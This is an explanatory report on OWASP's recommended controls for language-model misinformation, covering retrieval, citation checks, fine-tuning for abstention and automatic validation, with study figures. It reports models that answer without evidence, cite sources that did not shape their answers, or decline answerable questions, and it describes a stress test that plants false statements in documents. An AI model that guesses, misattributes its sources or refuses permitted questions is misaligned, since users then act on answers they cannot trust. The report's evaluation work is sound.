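# OWASP's recommended controls for misinformation from language models (LLM09:2025) and how well they work

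## What OWASP recommends and how to test it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. Its best-known documents are "Top 10" lists, each ranking the most serious risks in one kind of software and advising developers how to reduce them. In 2023 OWASP released its first Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Security teams use the list as a checklist when they plan and test a product, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Each entry's code gives its rank and edition, so LLM09:2025, which covers misinformation, is the ninth risk in the 2025 edition.

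The ninth entry used to be called "Overreliance", according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The new title, "Misinformation", shifted the emphasis from the person who believes a false answer to the system that produced it, but OWASP's text still covers both.

### What the entry covers

OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines misinformation as false or misleading output that appears credible. A major cause is hallucination, in which the model produces output that sounds plausible but is false or made up. OWASP says this happens when the model fills gaps in its training data with statistical patterns, without understanding the content. Other causes are biased training data and incomplete information. For example, an answer about a refund policy can mislead a customer by leaving out an exception that applies to them, even if it contains no invented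 facts.

OWASP describes overreliance as excessive trust in a model's output, shown by a failure to verify it. This is hard to count, because a user who never checks the output is overreliant even if every answer happens to be right and no harm results. Researchers need an event they can record in experiments, so they define overreliance as accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. One obstacle to appropriate reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

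OWASP lists misinformation as a security risk even though it can cause harm without an attacker. The entry gives two scenarios. In one, an attacker publishes malicious software under package names that coding assistants tend to invent. In the other, a company offers a medical diagnosis chatbot that is not accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. Most of the real cases in the entry also involve no attacker, such as Air Canada's liability for its chatbot's wrong advice and the fictitious court cases that ChatGPT gave to lawyers.

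### The eight controls

OWASP recommends eight controls and numbers them. The table keeps OWASP's order; the last column sorts them by where they act.

| | Control | What OWASP asks for | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieval-augmented generation | Fetch relevant, verified information from trusted databases while the model is answering | On the answer |
| 2 | Model fine-tuning | Improve the model's output through further training, embeddings or prompting techniques | On the answer |
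| 3 | Cross-verification and human oversight | Encourage users to compare output with trusted sources; have trained reviewers check critical material | On the person |
| 4 | Automatic validation mechanisms | Check key outputs by software, above all where the stakes are high | On the output, before use |
| 5 | Risk communication | Tell users about possible harms and limitations, misinformation included | On the person |
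| 6 | Secure coding practices | Keep wrong code suggestions from introducing vulnerabilities | On the output, before use |
| 7 | User interface design | Filter content, label AI-generated text, state the limits of reliability and the intended field of use | On the person |
| 8 | Training and education | Teach users the model's limitations, independent verification and critical thinking, with lessons specific to their field where needed | On the person |

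Two controls, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and fine-tuning, aim to improve the answer itself. RAG fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from, so the model depends less on its parametric knowledge, which is what it stored during training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OWASP's fine-tuning item also includes chain-of-thought prompting, even though this only asks a model to write out intermediate steps and doesn't change the model.

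Two more controls are meant to stop wrong answers before they do damage. Automatic validation uses software to check model output before anyone reads it or any system acts on it. Secure coding practices do a similar job for programs. A typical error there is package hallucination, in which a coding model recommends a software library that does not exist.

The other four of OWASP's eight controls work through people. This grouping is imperfect, since OWASP treats content filters as part of interface design even though they act on the output. But it follows the path of an answer through a working system better than OWASP's numbering does. OWASP lists human oversight third, ahead of automatic validation, but in operation the software check nearly always comes first, and people see only what it lets through.

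The entry contains no thresholds. OWASP recommends validating "key outputs" but doesn't define which outputs are key, and it asks for "properly trained" reviewers but sets no standard of training. Its scenario describes a medical chatbot that lacked "sufficient accuracy" without specifying how much accuracy would have been sufficient. OWASP also doesn't estimate how much each control reduces wrong answers or the harm from them. Its eleven references are mostly news stories and blog posts. A team can therefore adopt all eight controls and still not know whether its users act on fewer false answers.

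### The 2026 edition

OWASP published a new edition in August 2026, in which misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone, but this ranking also used incident data. Project founder Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort records into categories, and found 6,639 records (86%) detailed enough to sort. A vote among practitioners accounted for about three quarters of the final ranking, and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders kept the incident share small so that a single noisy year of data could not outweigh the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

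Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, while the incident count placed it near the top. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls this gap the widest in the list. Misinformation's rise of only two places fits a ranking that gives the vote 75% of the weight and incidents 25%. For example, a hypothetical risk ranked ninth by voters and second by incidents would have a weighted average rank of 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25.

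The incident data are a good reason to give misinformation more attention than practitioners had been giving it, but they cannot show that any control works. They also cannot supply an error rate, because nobody knows how many billions of answers the incidents came out of. The high count for misinformation may partly reflect weak defences. Prompt injection, which is input that changes a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend, is the opposite case. It tops the 2026 list, yet on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight it hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. The count for misinformation may also reflect visibility, since a fictitious precedent in a court filing is easy for a journalist to find.

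The definition of misinformation has also widened. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it now covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. An agent is a system in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks, often with nobody approving each step. Invicti quotes OWASP as saying that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Invicti imagines a coding assistant that files a critical report about a vulnerability that does not exist, and an engineer who then spends three hours looking for it. The same assistant could do more damage if it had permission to change live systems.

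Accounts of the new entry's recommended controls show a matching shift. Infosecurity Magazine lists grounding outputs in authoritative and current sources, and having the model verify claims before it acts. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) also puts retrieval first, but pairs it with human review before high-stakes actions. The 2025 entry already recommended trusted sources and oversight of critical material. The new emphasis is on using current sources and on checking claims before an action, not just before a reader believes them. The two summaries differ on who should verify the claims, which matters because a model that checks its own claims may repeat its mistake. Both are too short to show whether OWASP kept all eight earlier controls.

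The wider advice in the 2026 edition is to design the system around the model so that failures do little harm, rather than try to build a model that nobody can fool. When OWASP (2026) announced the edition, Wilson called for "enforceable controls" around what AI systems can access, decide and do. For misinformation, this means limiting what a wrong answer can trigger as well as making wrong answers rarer. OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, first published in December 2025, and a team whose model acts through tools needs both lists.

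Misinformation is seventh in OWASP's 2026 list (LLM07:2026), according to Invicti, Infosecurity Magazine and an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* lists it eighth and also gets several other ranks wrong. Citations of the new entry should include the year, because LLM07:2025 was system prompt leakage.

### What to measure

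OWASP supplies no metrics for its eight controls, so a team has to choose its own. Four metrics cover most of what the controls are meant to change.

The wrong-answer rate is the share of questions to which the system gives a wrong answer. A system that declines every question has a wrong-answer rate of zero, so the figure means little without the abstention rate, the share of questions the system declines because the evidence is insufficient. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. After an adjustment, it declines 400 of them and gets 60 of the other 600 wrong. Its wrong-answer rate has fallen from 10% to 6%, but 10% of the answers it gives are still wrong, so those answers are no more accurate than before. A team should report both rates and how many of the declined questions the system could have answered correctly.

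For systems that name their sources, a team can measure citation support, the share of cited claims that the cited page backs. High citation support does not make an answer true. An answer is grounded if the documents the system was given support it, so an answer that accurately repeats a price from an out-of-date list is grounded but wrong. Citation faithfulness is separate from support and concerns whether the cited page influenced the answer or the system attached it afterwards. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the system, whereas a reviewer can judge support by reading the page.

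The last measure is reliance, which requires both the share of wrong answers that people accept and the share of right answers that they accept. A single acceptance rate doesn't distinguish careful readers from merely suspicious ones. A stern warning label may well reduce acceptance of wrong answers, but if it reduces acceptance of right answers by the same proportion, readers have not become better at telling the two apart.

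### An invented example with 1,000 answers

In a hypothetical example, a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. An automatic check catches 40 of those. Readers see the other 10, catch 3 and act on 7.

The overall rate of seven in a thousand looks low mainly because the check filtered out wrong answers before readers saw them. Readers accepted 7 of the 10 wrong answers that reached them, or 70%. If an agent acts directly on whatever passes the check, with no reader in between, it will act on all 10.

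The test also needs to count how many right answers are blocked or rejected. Suppose the check blocks 50 of the 950 right answers, so 900 reach the readers. More than half of the answers it blocked were then right, which somebody will notice. If the readers reject 9 of the 900, they can tell right from wrong to some extent. If they reject 270, or 30%, they are rejecting right and wrong answers at the same rate, and rejecting answers at random at that rate would be expected to catch the same 3 errors.

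It is tempting to estimate the combined effect of two controls by testing each one separately and multiplying. Suppose that the readers, tested alone on all 50 wrong answers, catch 30 and miss 20, a miss rate of 40%. The check misses 10 of the 50, or 20%. Multiplication predicts that both will miss 50 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 4 wrong answers. The example has 7, because the quantity that belongs in the sum is the readers' miss rate on errors that the check has already missed:

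wrong answers acted on = wrong answers × check's miss rate × readers' miss rate on what the check missed

Here that is 50 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 7. If the readers had also missed all 10 errors that the check missed, the total would be 10. If they had caught all 10, it would be zero. Each control performs equally well in all three cases, and only the overlap between their misses changes.

Software checks and human readers probably miss some of the same errors. Both easily catch obviously absurd answers, and the errors that get past the software tend to be fluent, specific and nearly right. Both may also rely on the same evidence. If the software compares an answer with an outdated document and the reader then opens that document, both will miss the same error. Readers who know that a check has run may also read less carefully. The most useful second control is therefore one that misses different errors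 from the first, even if it scores lower on its own.

Teams should therefore test readers on errors that the automatic check missed, but they will soon run short of examples. If readers catch three out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Collecting a few hundred such errors from live traffic could take months. It is quicker to plant known wrong answers among real ones in a test where nobody will act on them, as long as each planted error has first passed the automatic check.

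## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

OWASP's first control is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which is meant to ground a model's answers in retrieved sources. RAG has several steps, and each can introduce errors.

### How RAG works and where errors enter

A RAG system for the video game Minecraft shows the steps on a small scale. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built it for *DeclineCraft* to test whether models respond that they don't have an answer when they lack one.

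Someone first has to choose the documents. Thakur and colleagues used the 2,642 pages of a game's wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025. A collection like this has nothing about later events and includes its writers' mistakes, and the later steps have to use it as it is.

Software then splits the pages into passages short enough to search, in this case 11,612 passages of about 1,500 characters each. A split can separate a rule from its exception. If a shop's refund policy is in one passage and the exclusion of sale items is in the next, the system may retrieve only the policy and give an incomplete answer.

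The next step is to index the passages. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. An embedding index stores a list of numbers for each passage, calculated so that similar meanings get similar numbers, which lets the system match "money back" with "refund". If nobody rebuilds the index after a page changes, the system keeps retrieving the old text.

The system ranks passages by their relevance to the question and gives the top few to the model. Thakur and colleagues combined both kinds of index and took the top five passages. For 91% of the questions that could be answered from the wiki, those five included the passage that the question came from. For the other 9%, the model did not receive that passage, although it was in the collection.

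The model then writes an answer from the passages, but it can misread them, combine them wrongly or fill a gap with what it learned in training. Many systems also prompt the model to cite a passage for each claim, and the cited passage may not support the claim. The system should abstain when the passages are not enough to answer from, but it can answer without evidence or decline a question that the documents do answer.

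### A test of three commercial products

In August 2026, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared commercial RAG products from OpenAI, Google (Gemini) and CustomGPT.ai with a model without retrieval. Each system answered 1,000 short factual questions three times. The products all searched the same 1,000 web documents, one collected for each question. The authors, who work for CustomGPT.ai, had three models from different companies grade the answers with the product names hidden, and they published their logs.

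Retrieval made by far the largest difference, cutting the share of wrong responses from about 56% to 2–3%. The conditions were favourable, since the collection had a document for every question and every question had a short answer. A company whose documents have gaps, or whose users ask for analysis, should expect a smaller improvement.

For 18 of the questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer, and Do Rosario and colleagues kept these questions to test abstention.

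| Product | Right | Wrong | Declined | Answered when the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 2% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 3% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 2% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

The Gemini product answered 53 of its 54 trials on these questions and got 33 right, apparently from what its model learned in training. Guesses about public facts often succeed, but a model is unlikely to have learned the contents of a company's contracts or a clinic's records, so a system that guesses in the same way would probably make up answers about them. In their paper, do Rosario and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

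The test used only 18 questions, and repeating them added little because the products responded almost identically each time. CustomGPT.ai's 16.7% is 3 questions and OpenAI's 22.2% is 4. CustomGPT.ai's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 39%, so the test is too small to rank those two products. But the gap between them and Gemini is too wide to be chance.

The products also worked under different instructions. OpenAI's and Gemini's received a message with instructions to answer from the documents and wording to use when declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a message with each question, so its product never got the instruction to decline, yet it declined most often. Gemini's result shows that the instruction can have almost no effect.

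CustomGPT.ai's caution led its product to decline 289 times on questions that the collection could answer. In 258 of those cases, its search had found nothing to cite. Excluding the 18 questions, nearly all the wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai and Gemini came with retrieved sources, so a system that declines only when its search finds nothing would still have given them.

### When a system should answer

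Gemini's product had the highest accuracy of the three because it almost never declined. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks reward answering over declining. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers then tune models to do well on such tests. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main existing benchmarks are scored, and think that adding more hallucination tests would not be enough.

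Do Rosario and colleagues applied the idea to RAG products with a score that charges for errors:

score = share right − k × share wrong

A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and an abstention scores 0. If a system has a probability p of being right, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average, so the system should answer only if p is at least k/(k + 1). This threshold is 80% for k = 4 and 90% for k = 9.

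With k at 4, a hypothetical system that answers every question and gets 90% right and 10% wrong scores 0.90 − 4 × 0.10 = 0.50. A second hypothetical system that gets 80% right and 2% wrong and declines 18% scores 0.80 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.72. Per hundred questions, the second system gives 10 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher whenever k is above 10/8, or 1.25.

The right value of k depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a medical chatbot needs a higher value than a film guide. The threshold also relies on accurate confidence estimates. At k = 4, a system that puts its confidence at 80% but is right only 60% of the time loses an average of one point per answer (0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1).

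At k = 4, OpenAI's product scored 0.862, Gemini's 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.767, while the model without retrieval scored −1.933. At k = 9, CustomGPT.ai moved ahead of Gemini, but only because the study counts any answer to the 18 questions as wrong, even if it is factually right. Without that rule, Gemini would have stayed ahead by about 0.03. The rule makes sense for a product advertised as answering only from its documents, but it is harsh on one that isn't.

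### Insufficient and wrong documents

Independent studies also find that models often answer questions even when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer. Passages on the right subject can be insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Sufficient passages can also be wrong, since the definition doesn't require the answer they support to be true.

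Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 declined to answer less often with retrieval. The share of questions declined fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some of this drop is intended, since the retrieved passages answered some of the questions. But when the passages were insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of declining.

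Thakur and colleagues isolated that problem by asking 27 models 300 questions that their copy of the Minecraft wiki could not answer, because the questions were about things added to the game after the copy's date, such as copper horse armour. On average, the models responded that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% with it. Rates with retrieval ranged from 13% to 88%, and neither larger nor newer models did reliably better. Some responses said that copper armour did not exist, although the wiki copy was too old to show that.

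When the models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, the average fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). The experiment does not isolate the cause, but one case offers a possible clue. A model correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after further searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

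Retrieval can also make a system too cautious. In *MuninAI* (2026), all three models tested scored lower with a fixed set of retrieved documents than with none. Two of them declined questions because the documents didn't contain the answer, including questions they could have answered from what they had learned in training. The third usually stopped without giving a final answer.

Checking whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question works best before the model writes its answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compared methods for detecting gaps in the evidence, using questions about fabricated news that could not have been in any model's training data. Four methods that assessed the evidence from a finished answer did barely better than chance. Joren and colleagues gave a model only the question and the passages, and it correctly classified the passages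 as sufficient or insufficient in 93% of 115 test examples.

Grounding answers in documents doesn't help if the documents are wrong. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered one statement in a document so that it supported a false answer, then tested 15 systems on questions that each had answered correctly without documents. The systems adopted the planted error more often when told to put the documents first than when allowed to override them with prior knowledge. The difference was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. For GPT-5.6 on one set, the rate rose from about 8% to 20%. A strict instruction to follow the documents is meant to stop a model from guessing, but it also makes the model repeat more of the documents' mistakes.

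### Three ways a citation can fail

A model may cite a web page that doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses were invented, and software can catch most of these.

More often the page exists but does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote cited reports on 130 research queries. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but only 39–77% of the cited claims had support on the page. The method was somewhat strict, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. Still, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the claim is right.

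Citation support also fell as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Small models that write from a fixed set of documents also sometimes cite sources that don't support their claims. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) gave two such models up to 15 documents each and asked for long reports. The cited document did not support the claim in 93 of 301 citations (31%) from the 3-billion-parameter model and 107 of 572 (19%) from the 8-billion-parameter model.

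Finally, a cited page can support a claim without having influenced the answer, because the model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that fits. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization and reports that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model and added a control. They copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added the four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary. Citations moved to the altered passage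 for 9–15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. These figures show how easily matching words can redirect a citation, but they do not directly measure how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, traced the internal computations of an 8-billion-parameter model and reached a compatible result. Its citations depended heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document.

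A team can test faithfulness on its own system with a method from *Cited but Unused* (2026). The team replaces a fact with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, including their titles, and asks the question again. The model used the passages if its answer changes to match, and relied on parametric knowledge if it still gives the original fact. The distinction matters most where documents change often. A system that answers with a memorized price while citing the current price list looks reliable until the price changes, and may then keep giving the old one.

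### Audits of legal and news tools

Legal publishers were early to sell RAG as a cure for hallucination, and in 2023 LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, tested LexisNexis's research tool and two from Thomson Reuters. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot. Those figures are for 2024 products, but a public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported a similar problem, saying the Lexis and Westlaw tools often cited real cases that did not support the stated principle. This is one user's account and doesn't include a measured error rate.

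The newest follow-up, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), tested eight research systems, which paired two search methods with four models, and did not retest the commercial tools. The 317 questions concerned the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and a civil code in French. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. For the best system, keyword search with GPT-5, the rate was 8% on the civil code and 20% on the GDPR. Much of the GDPR rate is due to the length of the answers, which averaged 18 claims each. Only 1.5% of those claims lacked support. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so current systems may do better.

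The largest audit in news is the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of answers, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Because the 45% includes sourcing problems, a closer measure of wrong answers is the 20% that had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The results were somewhat better than those of a BBC study from earlier that year, and the assistants have changed again since.

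### The choices that matter most

The first thing to check is document coverage. Do Rosario and colleagues measured a large fall in wrong answers with a collection that could answer 98% of the questions. A team can estimate its own coverage by checking by hand whether its documents answer a sample of real user questions. This also turns up outdated pages, which a model with strict instructions is likely to repeat. If the collection can't cover everything, the system can search trusted sources first and the open web only when those fail. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*.

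The team should instruct the system to abstain when the passages are insufficient, and test whether it does. The team can build the test from real questions by removing the documents that answer them and confirming that no others in the collection do. The test needs far more than 18 questions. With 300, an observed failure rate of 10% would mean a true rate between about 7% and 14%. The test also needs answerable questions, to show how often the system abstains when it should answer. It should include questions that rest on a false assumption, such as one about the deadline for a form that nobody has to file. Das et al. and Haque et al. both found these especially likely to produce false answers.

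The third choice is to let the system cite only pages that it retrieved. Software can enforce this by comparing each cited address with the search results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) analysed logs of real ChatGPT use in which 159,580 of 168,510 cited addresses (95%) were among the search results. The other 8,930 may include real and useful pages, but the logs do not show that the system found them by searching. The rule keeps out invented addresses but does not ensure that a page supports the claim. The system should therefore also store the exact passage behind each citation, so that a reviewer or a program can check the claim against it without searching the whole page.

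## Adjusting the model and checking its output automatically

OWASP's second control, fine-tuning, changes the model itself, whereas retrieval changes its input. Automatic validation and secure coding test the model's output.

Fine-tuning trains a model on example questions with the desired answers. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. Besides chain-of-thought prompting, OWASP names parameter-efficient tuning, which makes training cheaper by training far fewer numbers. Its best-known form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. A weight table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can build its correction from two thin tables, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

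Whether fine-tuning reduces wrong answers depends mostly on what the examples teach. Teaching a model new facts has had nearly the opposite effect of teaching it to abstain.

### Teaching new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a Google model on short factual questions. They first sorted the facts by how reliably the model could already give them, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave it correctly in repeated attempts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, it began to give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly.

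The damage came late in training. A model trained only on unknown facts still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best when training stopped early, but only 55.8% once it had memorized the whole training set. After equally long training on facts it had sometimes got right beforehand, it correctly answered 97.5% of those questions. Gekhman and colleagues therefore suggest stopping early or removing unfamiliar facts from the training set.

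*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect on small open models and looked for its cause. Accuracy on known facts fell about 15 percentage points from its peak. The researchers then taught a model about invented places, which had either names like real ones, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real locations by 39 points, while learning a million with codes lowered it by at most 4. The loss therefore came from new facts overwriting old ones that the model represented in a similar way, not from a lack of capacity. This is a bad sign for a company that wants to train a model on a product range whose names resemble last year's.

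Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation to reduce the loss of accuracy on old facts to about 2 points. They briefly trained the model on familiar facts, froze a copy, and then penalized the model during further training whenever its outputs drifted from the copy's. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. LoRA left accuracy on old facts close to its level after standard fine-tuning, so a team that chooses parameter-efficient tuning to save money can't count on it to preserve the model's existing knowledge. Retrieval is a better way to supply facts that change, because replacing a document is easier than retraining a model.

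### Teaching a model to abstain

Training on correct answers alone also teaches a model to always answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each question and training favours those with higher rewards. The reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A simpler version also gave −1 for abstaining. The table shows averages over four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answering with the help of retrieved documents.

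| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Reward that punishes abstaining | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Reward that leaves abstaining neutral | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers did more harm without retrieval, raising wrong answers from 53.1% to 75.2%. Training with the neutral reward cut wrong answers to 20.5% and reduced right answers only slightly.

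Training with the neutral reward did more than increase refusals. With retrieval, it also cut the error rate on questions the model answered from 59% to 30%. That rate is still far too high for most products, and the reward is lenient. It matches the penalty score from the previous section with k = 1, so the model gets the most expected reward by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that changing the reward for abstention shifts the balance between accuracy and hallucination.

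A cruder method is to find the questions a model cannot answer and fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to them. In Wei and colleagues' test of a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, without retrieval, this cut wrong answers to 11.3%, but it also cut right answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. The neutral reward resulted in 12.9% wrong answers and 18.6% right ones. *KARL* (2026) reports reductions in hallucination of 38.6% and 20.3% for two models of similar size, with slightly higher accuracy. All of these models are small, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

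### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Newer "reasoning" models are trained to write out intermediate steps without a chain-of-thought prompt. The steps help with arithmetic and logic, but their effect on factual accuracy is disputed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but notes disagreement over whether this holds for fully trained models. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) draws one explanation from earlier studies, which is that a long chain of steps gives a model more places to introduce an unsupported claim and then build on it.

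*HalluWorld* (2026) gives the most useful comparison because it tested the same models with extended reasoning on and off. On questions the model could answer directly from the supplied context, reasoning cut the error rate from 2.8% to 1.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. On questions about what would happen next, the error rate rose from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus.

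How developers trained a model may matter more than how much it reasons. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about things that do not exist. Reasoning models hallucinated more than others overall, although they were more likely to abstain when asked directly whether the thing existed. But giving a model a larger reasoning budget did not raise its hallucination rate, and one model did better at the medium setting than at the low one. A team can reasonably turn reasoning on when the answer follows from the documents, but it should use its own questions to compare wrong-answer rates with and without reasoning.

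### Checks that look something up

Automatic validation should begin with questions that software can settle without judgement, such as whether a web address opens, whether a court case is in the database, or whether an order number belongs to the customer. These checks take few resources to run, and persuasive wording in the model's output cannot change their results.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, by Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, shows that a lookup can help separate invented links from real pages that have gone offline. Their checker requests each cited page and, if it is missing, searches the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy means that the page once existed, and no copy suggests that the model invented the address. The two problems need different fixes. Every dead link from four OpenAI search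 models appeared to be invented, so the fix is to restrict citations to retrieved pages. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were real pages that had gone offline, so the fix is a fresher search index.

Rao and colleagues then let three models use the checker while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the checker but kept proposing flagged links, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. The software around the model should therefore delete links that fail the check itself.

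The checker could not classify 10–20% of links, mostly because sites blocked automated visits or required payment. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked but accessible. Treating every unclassified link as invented would discard many good sources.

Scholarly references are harder to look up because a real one may contain a small mistake. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) searched two scholarly databases for 17,443 references that four models had written without retrieval. They scored each match, mainly on its title, and labelled the reference existing, fabricated or unresolved. No model had more than 47.5% of its references confirmed as existing under any set of instructions. When Claude Sonnet was told to cite only recent work, its confirmed share fell from 38.1% to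 11.9%. Nearly all the dates it gave were in the required range, and a check on format and dates would have passed these references.

In a manual check of 100 references, 31 of the 32 that the software labelled as existing were real. Of the 35 it labelled unresolved, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and the people checking could not tell whether the other 15 were real either. Unresolved references therefore need separate handling, such as review by a person.

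None of these lookups shows that a source backs the claim, and the previous section showed how often working links fail that test.

### Checks that judge support, and their false alarms

To check whether the cited sources support an answer, software splits the answer into separate claims and gives a second model each claim with the passage cited for it. The second model labels each claim as supported by the passage, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. It should see the passage itself because, as the previous section showed, methods that judge the evidence from the finished answer alone work poorly.

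A judge of this kind misses some wrong answers and flags some right ones. In the invented example from the first section, a system gave 1,000 answers, of which 50 were wrong, and a check caught 40 of the wrong ones. Suppose the check also flags 10% of the 950 right answers. It then raises 40 + 95 = 135 flags, and a reviewer who works through them will find nothing wrong in about 70% of cases. The check is still useful, because only 10 of the 865 answers that pass are wrong, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 1.2%.

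The share of real flags depends on how common errors were to begin with:

share of flags that are real = wrong answers caught ÷ (wrong answers caught + right answers flagged)

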